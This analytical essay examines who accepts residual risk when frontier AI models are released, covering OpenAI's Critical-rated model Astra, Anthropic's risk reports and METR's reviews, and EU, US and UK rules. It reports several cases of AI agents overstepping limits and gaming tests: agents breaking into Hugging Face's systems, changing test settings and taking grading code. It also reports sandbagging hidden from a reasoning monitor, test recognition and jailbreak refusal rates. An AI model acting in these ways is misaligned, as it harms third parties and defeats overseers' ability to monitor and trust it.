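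When OpenAI published version 2, it promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection seems right, because two executives could read the same safeguards report and reach opposite decisions on the release, and both would have followed the framework.

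In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It counts harm as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than in the older document. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would count under the new document but not the older one. Residual risk must be within "acceptable levels", which OpenAI judges using tiers that describe a model's abilities. If the risk is too high, OpenAI must add measures that "sufficiently minimize" it, but what is sufficient depends on "acceptable levels", which the framework doesn't define. More usefully, OpenAI must record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. A board could use this record to decide when to reopen a decision.

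### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved software tools. It also planned to do more testing before any release and to slow development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

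OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI took some of these steps in response to a July break-in by other OpenAI models. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

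Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. Working alone, Astra had taken 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and build a successful attack. Experts then noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of a hardened operating system.

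The outside evidence was more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges of its hardest type, which used real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for the lower rating and chose not to, which counts in its favour.

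In its post of 1 September, OpenAI also declared that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, so the public learned on the same day that the model was Critical and that OpenAI considered it safe enough to release. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with the system card, a long report on its tests and safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited access to its advanced cyber functions, first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". In tests that required writing code to prove that a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

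### The missing Critical standard

Under version 2 of the framework, if a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes such measures in detail only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

The update had apparently not appeared by the time of the release. On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the threshold met and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it did not strictly break its word. But the update was the obvious place to set out what a Critical model needs,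 and the person accepting the risk had no published standard to meet.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt. It stopped some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run once new safety and security requirements were in place, and it could argue that these were the Critical standard. But none of its four posts about the decision describes them that way, so an outsider cannot compare what OpenAI did with what the rule required.

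### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack important systems, and against Astra attacking those systems without being asked.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against criminals. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added software that scans conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a big improvement, but if an attacker could draw ten jailbreaks at random from a large pool of the same quality, the chance that at least one would work is still 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers may catch what the first one misses. The remaining risk depends on how often all the layers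 fail together against a patient attacker, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

Four outside companies also tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new techniques that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them before release. Both results are useful, but the outside result shows only that these testers found no serious jailbreak in the time they had.

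For the second danger, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to respect limits. It tested models on a nearly impossible task where they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. One reason is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.83% of tasks, against 2.56% for its predecessor.

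OpenAI's second line of defence is a monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

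These results came from experiments in which people told Astra to hide things. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the trap. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, agreed that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. Whoever accepted the risk therefore relied partly on test results that Astra might be able to manipulate, and had to trust that it would not.

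### Who accepted the risk

The system card's chapter on safeguards mentions the decision in one sentence, which says that an internal report informed the advisory group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. "Leadership" here means the chief executive or a delegate, by the definition in Appendix B. The sentence does not name the person, date the decision, or give the group's reasons or any reservations its members had.

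Several executives spoke about Astra in public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explaining the Critical finding to reporters, but this does not show that she accepted the risk. None of OpenAI's four posts mentions the advisory group or the board, so they do not show whether the board's committee examined the decision before the launch.

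OpenAI published only a summary of the internal report because the full version could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but it hardly applies to the signatory's name or to whether the advisers were unanimous.

Accounts also differ on how the advice was organised. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported a Financial Times story that at the end of July, about a week before the first warning about Astra, OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different people were responsible for different subjects. This division can work if someone adds up the risks, but Appendix B does not clearly assign that job to anyone.

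### The break-in at Hugging Face

The harm that had already occurred came from a model OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

METR published the findings of its investigation in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related incident on 19 July, in which five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading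 code.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The company had concentrated on its internal coding agents and on the main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. After the break-in, it cut many research systems off from the internet and extended the monitoring. An alert about a serious breach now pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

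The break-in exposes a gap in the sign-off, because the chief executive's decision under Appendix B mostly concerns deployments, and the tests that inform it are run beforehand. The framework also calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do, so testing a model can be more dangerous than selling it. The framework allows OpenAI to assess a model during development if it expects severe risks at that stage, but none of the four posts names anyone who accepted the risk of running this test. A rule like the one in MIL-STD-882E would have required someone to accept the risk to outsiders before the test began.

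### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack, not the release of Astra. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

OpenAI's own framework may help the state because it describes this kind of failure. In April 2025, 15 months before the attack, OpenAI warned that a model with High cyber abilities and enough autonomy might get past its monitoring and its sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain it. OpenAI could still answer that nobody foresaw hundreds of agents organising themselves through a message board. The British cases on workplace safety also involved disputes over how precisely a defendant must have foreseen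 an accident.

In September, before the suit, OpenAI said that later tests indicated the safeguards it used on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. This reassures customers, but it also suggests that OpenAI already had precautions that would have worked and was not using all of them in the test. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off refusals, because the test was meant to measure what the model could do. But isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it would not have spoiled the measurement. In an English court under the 1974 Act, OpenAI would have to prove that using the missing precautions was not reasonably practicable, and explain why it was able to add many of them within weeks of the attack.

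### How far, who and who answers

OpenAI requires its safeguards to be good enough, and meeting that standard involved weeks of delay and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But once the signatory judged the safeguards sufficient, the framework did not require anyone to consider waiting another month or offering the whole model only to vetted customers at first. The British test of gross disproportion would have required someone to explain why the burden of those options was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

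Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate can accept the residual risk of either a High or a Critical model, and the delegate need not hold any minimum rank. In the US military, by contrast, greater risks require acceptance at a higher level. OpenAI does have the advantage of keeping Astra's weights, which lets the chief executive or the board withdraw the model within hours.

The framework provides for "corrective action" when someone breaks its rules, but it sets no penalty for accepting a risk that turns out badly. California has sued the company, not an executive. The PRA was able to fine Carlos Abarca over TSB's failed migration because the bank had recorded his duties and he had signed the assurance to the board. If Astra caused a disaster, investigators would first have to find out who had accepted the risk.

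## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside review

Anthropic requires two people to approve a release, while OpenAI requires one. Every few months, Anthropic also publishes a long report on how dangerous it believes its models are. METR has reviewed several of these reports, sometimes with access to non-public material, and its reviews provide some outside evidence of how well Anthropic judges its own residual risk.

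### The chief executive, the officer and the Trust

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a risk report, which assesses the risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting development and deployment plans may go ahead.

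The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member who runs the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports of rule-breaking. The officer also interprets unclear parts of the policy, including those that limit the officer's own approvals. The policy does not specify what happens if the two signatories disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer's approval is a weaker check than it looks.

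Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes risk reports. It promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. If Anthropic concludes that a model used only by staff could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

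The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors. After the two executives approve a risk report, they send it to the board and the Trust with their decision and the internal criticism. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy itself after consulting the Trust, but none of these powers lets the board or the Trust block a release.

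The board and the Trust do have to approve a risk report in one case, when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A veto makes sense here, because a company could use this argument to justify almost any risk as long as its competitors were equally reckless. But management writes the report and so largely determines whether the veto applies. If management concludes that the risk is low, it doesn't need the marginal-risk argument, and the two executives can approve the report alone.

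Ordinarily, the policy gives nobody outside management the power to stop a release. The board presumably keeps a board's usual power to overrule or replace the chief executive, and the Trust can influence the board through the directors it appoints. But the directors would have to overrule a decision management had already made, and as at OpenAI, the release goes ahead if they do nothing. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

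### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safeguards

Anthropic's rules used to be stricter on paper. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. For example, a model that crossed the threshold for helping amateurs with biological weapons needed a level of protection called ASL-3, against both misuse and theft of the weights. If Anthropic could not provide this protection or an adequate temporary substitute, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also had to pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also made the decisions then, but had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead.

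Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes goals for its own safety work, which it calls public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its progress towards them. It separately lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own. One is that once AI can largely automate AI research, a developer should be able to show that no insider could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer's controls would have to cover everyone up to the chief executive, who at Anthropic is one of the two people who approve the risk.

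Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

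One objection is that Anthropic removed the rule that could have forced it to stop, and did so before the rule had burdened it much. By its own account, it had met the ASL-3 requirements at a reasonable cost. Since the first version in 2023, some people in the AI safety community had doubted that the company would ever pause, or that the Trust would be a meaningful check. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, or strong evidence that all its rivals have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

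In Anthropic's defence, the old rules were less strict than they looked. Management decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company had never properly defined the safeguards for the higher thresholds. But version 2.2 was useful in doubtful cases, because Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The Health and Safety at Work Act similarly requires an employer to prove that it did enough. Under version 3, Anthropic can explain the same doubt in a report and go ahead.

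More now depends on the judgment of the people in charge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic had tried out the idea before it rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but not fully negligible". It considered the danger that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would act on its own in ways that helped bring about a later catastrophe. For instance, a model that Anthropic uses heavily in its own research might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

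The latest full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was an unreleased model, labelled Model 2, which was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

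The argument for "low" consists of eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm without being noticed. It then argues that the misalignment it already knows about should cause little harm. The third claim is that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence:

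- its experience with earlier models;
- experiments with training processes that it deliberately designed to be adversarial;
- an examination of how it trained the models in question;
- an assessment of the models' behaviour.

The fourth claim is that Anthropic also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The fifth and sixth concern whether the company's defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. These defences include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and software that monitors what models do inside the company. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model.

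Anthropic announced the new reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it states all eight claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it considers severe hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely", and thinks its defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the defences work. If a misaligned model always tried to cause a catastrophe, the chance of one would then be 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 50. Another reader might take them to mean 1% and 80%, which gives 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Both readers could agree with every claim and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk that Anthropic accepted.

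Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may help find errors but is poor evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic also disclosed mistakes, several of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring, and the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It also exposed models' written reasoning to grading quite often during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader but reveals less to a monitor about what the model is doing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had also failed for eleven months to notice a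 gap in one of the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. It also raised its rating of that risk, but no rating in the report is above "low". The executives therefore did not need the marginal-risk argument, and the policy did not require a vote of the board or the Trust.

### What METR could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

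This kind of agreement is uncomfortable for whoever signed the report. Good behaviour may carry over to a model's successor, but if a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to do serious damage unnoticed, the company loses that protection as it succeeds in making its models more capable. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5, after the report's cut-off date. An acceptance based on METR's reasons would need an expiry date, like those US agencies normally put on their computer security authorisations.

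The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the 186-page public version would therefore have overestimated one of the main defences.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could remove passages or veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after showing Anthropic the text. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers probably would not have learned of it. Under the policy, a full external review gives the reviewer more freedom, including to criticise the company's conduct, as long as the reviewer keeps confidential information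 secret. The policy requires such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

METR read the report before commenting on it, whereas QinetiQ had supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep its models in use, so METR was acting as an adviser.

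### A threshold almost crossed

METR had better access for its next reviews. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems. METR used extensive non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if AI progress is running, or is likely to run, at double the normal pace, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If larger computers and better methods together increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a normal year, a year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

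The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but gave readers very little information. It would cover both a factor of 1.2 and a factor of 1.97, which on the same ninefold baseline would mean gains of 14-fold and 76-fold in a year.

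METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most researchers working on the question at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the conclusion, much as they previously had to take Anthropic's.

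Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A document about the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the filing, stated that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

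The policy requires a full external review once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and the filing named no model. The executives who approve the next risk report could therefore argue that the report still doesn't need a full external review. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting one anyway.

### Six weeks' delay and a pause on releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei used the same executive authority to hold models back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now had to slow down enough to handle the risks. Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the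 company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models until it has better filters against misuse.

Amodei called these steps voluntary and unilateral. Since April the policy had explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thought fit. The decision is good evidence that a chief executive can accept a commercial cost for safety, which sceptics of self-regulation tend to doubt. It is weaker evidence for the policy, which did not force the pause and does not specify how good the filters must be before releases resume. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that themselves.

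In the short term, the pause on releases could protect third parties more than the delay in training, because criminals cannot misuse a model they have no access to.

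## What laws and public proposals say about who decides

No law in the European Union, California or New York would make Anthropic ask an official before it ends its pause on releases. Their AI laws mostly require a developer to write down how it judges risk, and differ in what officials can do if they disagree with its judgment.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the company must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify how much risk may remain or who may accept it.

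The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers both. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

A company that follows the chapter must decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of model capability. It then judges whether each risk and the total risk are acceptable, and must leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. Suppose the company with the software-flaw model sets a tier at solving half of a set of expert hacking tasks. Its model solves 42%, but the company thinks users could add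 ten percentage points with better prompts. It should then treat the model as having reached the tier. It may still find the risk acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough, but it must justify that in writing.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not develop, sell or use the model until it has dealt with the problem. This rule is stricter than anything in American law. But the company defines the tiers, chooses the margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable, so a lenient company and a cautious one could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

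The code is more specific about responsibilities within the company. It treats them as properly allocated if four roles are filled. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the risks. The executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research or product development, own the risks. Another executive, who must not run that business, supports and monitors their work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangement works. The risk owner controls the activity, as a British duty holder does, but also has a commercial interest in going ahead, which a station commander does not. This is presumably why the code includes a second executive without that interest.

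The code does not expressly make any of these people the signatory. But the company must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment, and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. If OpenAI followed the code when it released Astra, the AI Office should have received an account of the decision that the public has not seen.

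The code also calls for tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company can release the model without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself and to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission therefore has real power over models, except those whose weights are already public.

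### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. SB 53 sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and it lets each company choose who signs off the risk.

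The developer must also obey its own framework, which turns a company policy into a legal duty. This may have the unwelcome effect of encouraging vague policies, because a state lawyer can prove a breach of a precise promise much more easily than a breach of a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

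Under California's SB 53, a developer releasing a model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any role outsiders played in them. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million. SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release or take a model off the market.

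*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design. It says that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

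The report is advice to California, not state policy. One person who worked on it has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. The state's own recommendations will come from its Department of Technology, which SB 53 requires to report every year from 1 January 2027. They will address which models and developers the law should cover, not who may accept a risk.

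SB 53 gives officials limited means to verify what developers tell them. They can read the summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over a false statement, but the law gives them no right to enter a developer's offices or test its models. On most points, they would know no more than readers of Anthropic's public risk report.

### New York's RAISE Act

*Trust but Verify* notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The New York law, the RAISE Act, was stricter in the version legislators passed in June 2025, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would still have judged the risk first, but a court could have ruled on whether that judgment was right.

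Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended Act closely follows SB 53 but is stricter in some details. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks, will oversee developers. The Act applies from 1 January 2027. As in California, the developer decides how much risk to accept, and nobody in government can reject that decision.

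### The signature in SB 1047

California came closer to requiring a personal signature in 2024. SB 1047, which the legislature passed that August, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would have barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained.

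Each year the developer would also have sent the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The final text required the statement to cover:

- the critical harms the model might cause or make possible;
- the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, even if staff followed it;
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including what the officer had read and which outsiders the officer had relied on.

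The second item comes close to describing the residual risk. The third concerns the kind of checking that Carlos Abarca neglected at TSB, and an officer who had to describe that checking in writing would probably have read more carefully.

But the officer would have certified that the company had obeyed the law, not that the residual risk was acceptable, and the first statement would have been due up to 30 days after the model's release. An earlier version of the bill made officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024 after industry objections, leaving only civil penalties. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

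Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair objection to the bill's threshold, but it has little bearing on whether an officer should have to sign. SB 53, which Newsom signed into law a year later, also has a size threshold but doesn't require an officer's signature.

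### The White House commitments

The US government has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some reports list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and says it keeps the United States on a course of self-regulation.

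The commitment had no dates until December, when the companies agreed deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

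All of this is voluntary. The companies write the standards and hire the auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committee will check whether the company kept its promises, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the same executives would still accept the risk. But if an auditor found that a company had ignored its own standards, the company's directors would have a reason to act. An independent committee could also be a bigger change for Nvidia and Meta, which have no public benefit trust or comparable body.

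Supporters of light regulation see the informality as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One of them is surely what happens when a company misses a deadline. The commitment may be "morally binding", but its terms set no legal penalty for breaking it.

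### The Commons committee and a duty to prevent harm

British MPs have proposed moving part of the decision to the state. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee lists ten gaps in British arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Others include no legal right for officials to examine a model, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt a deployment.

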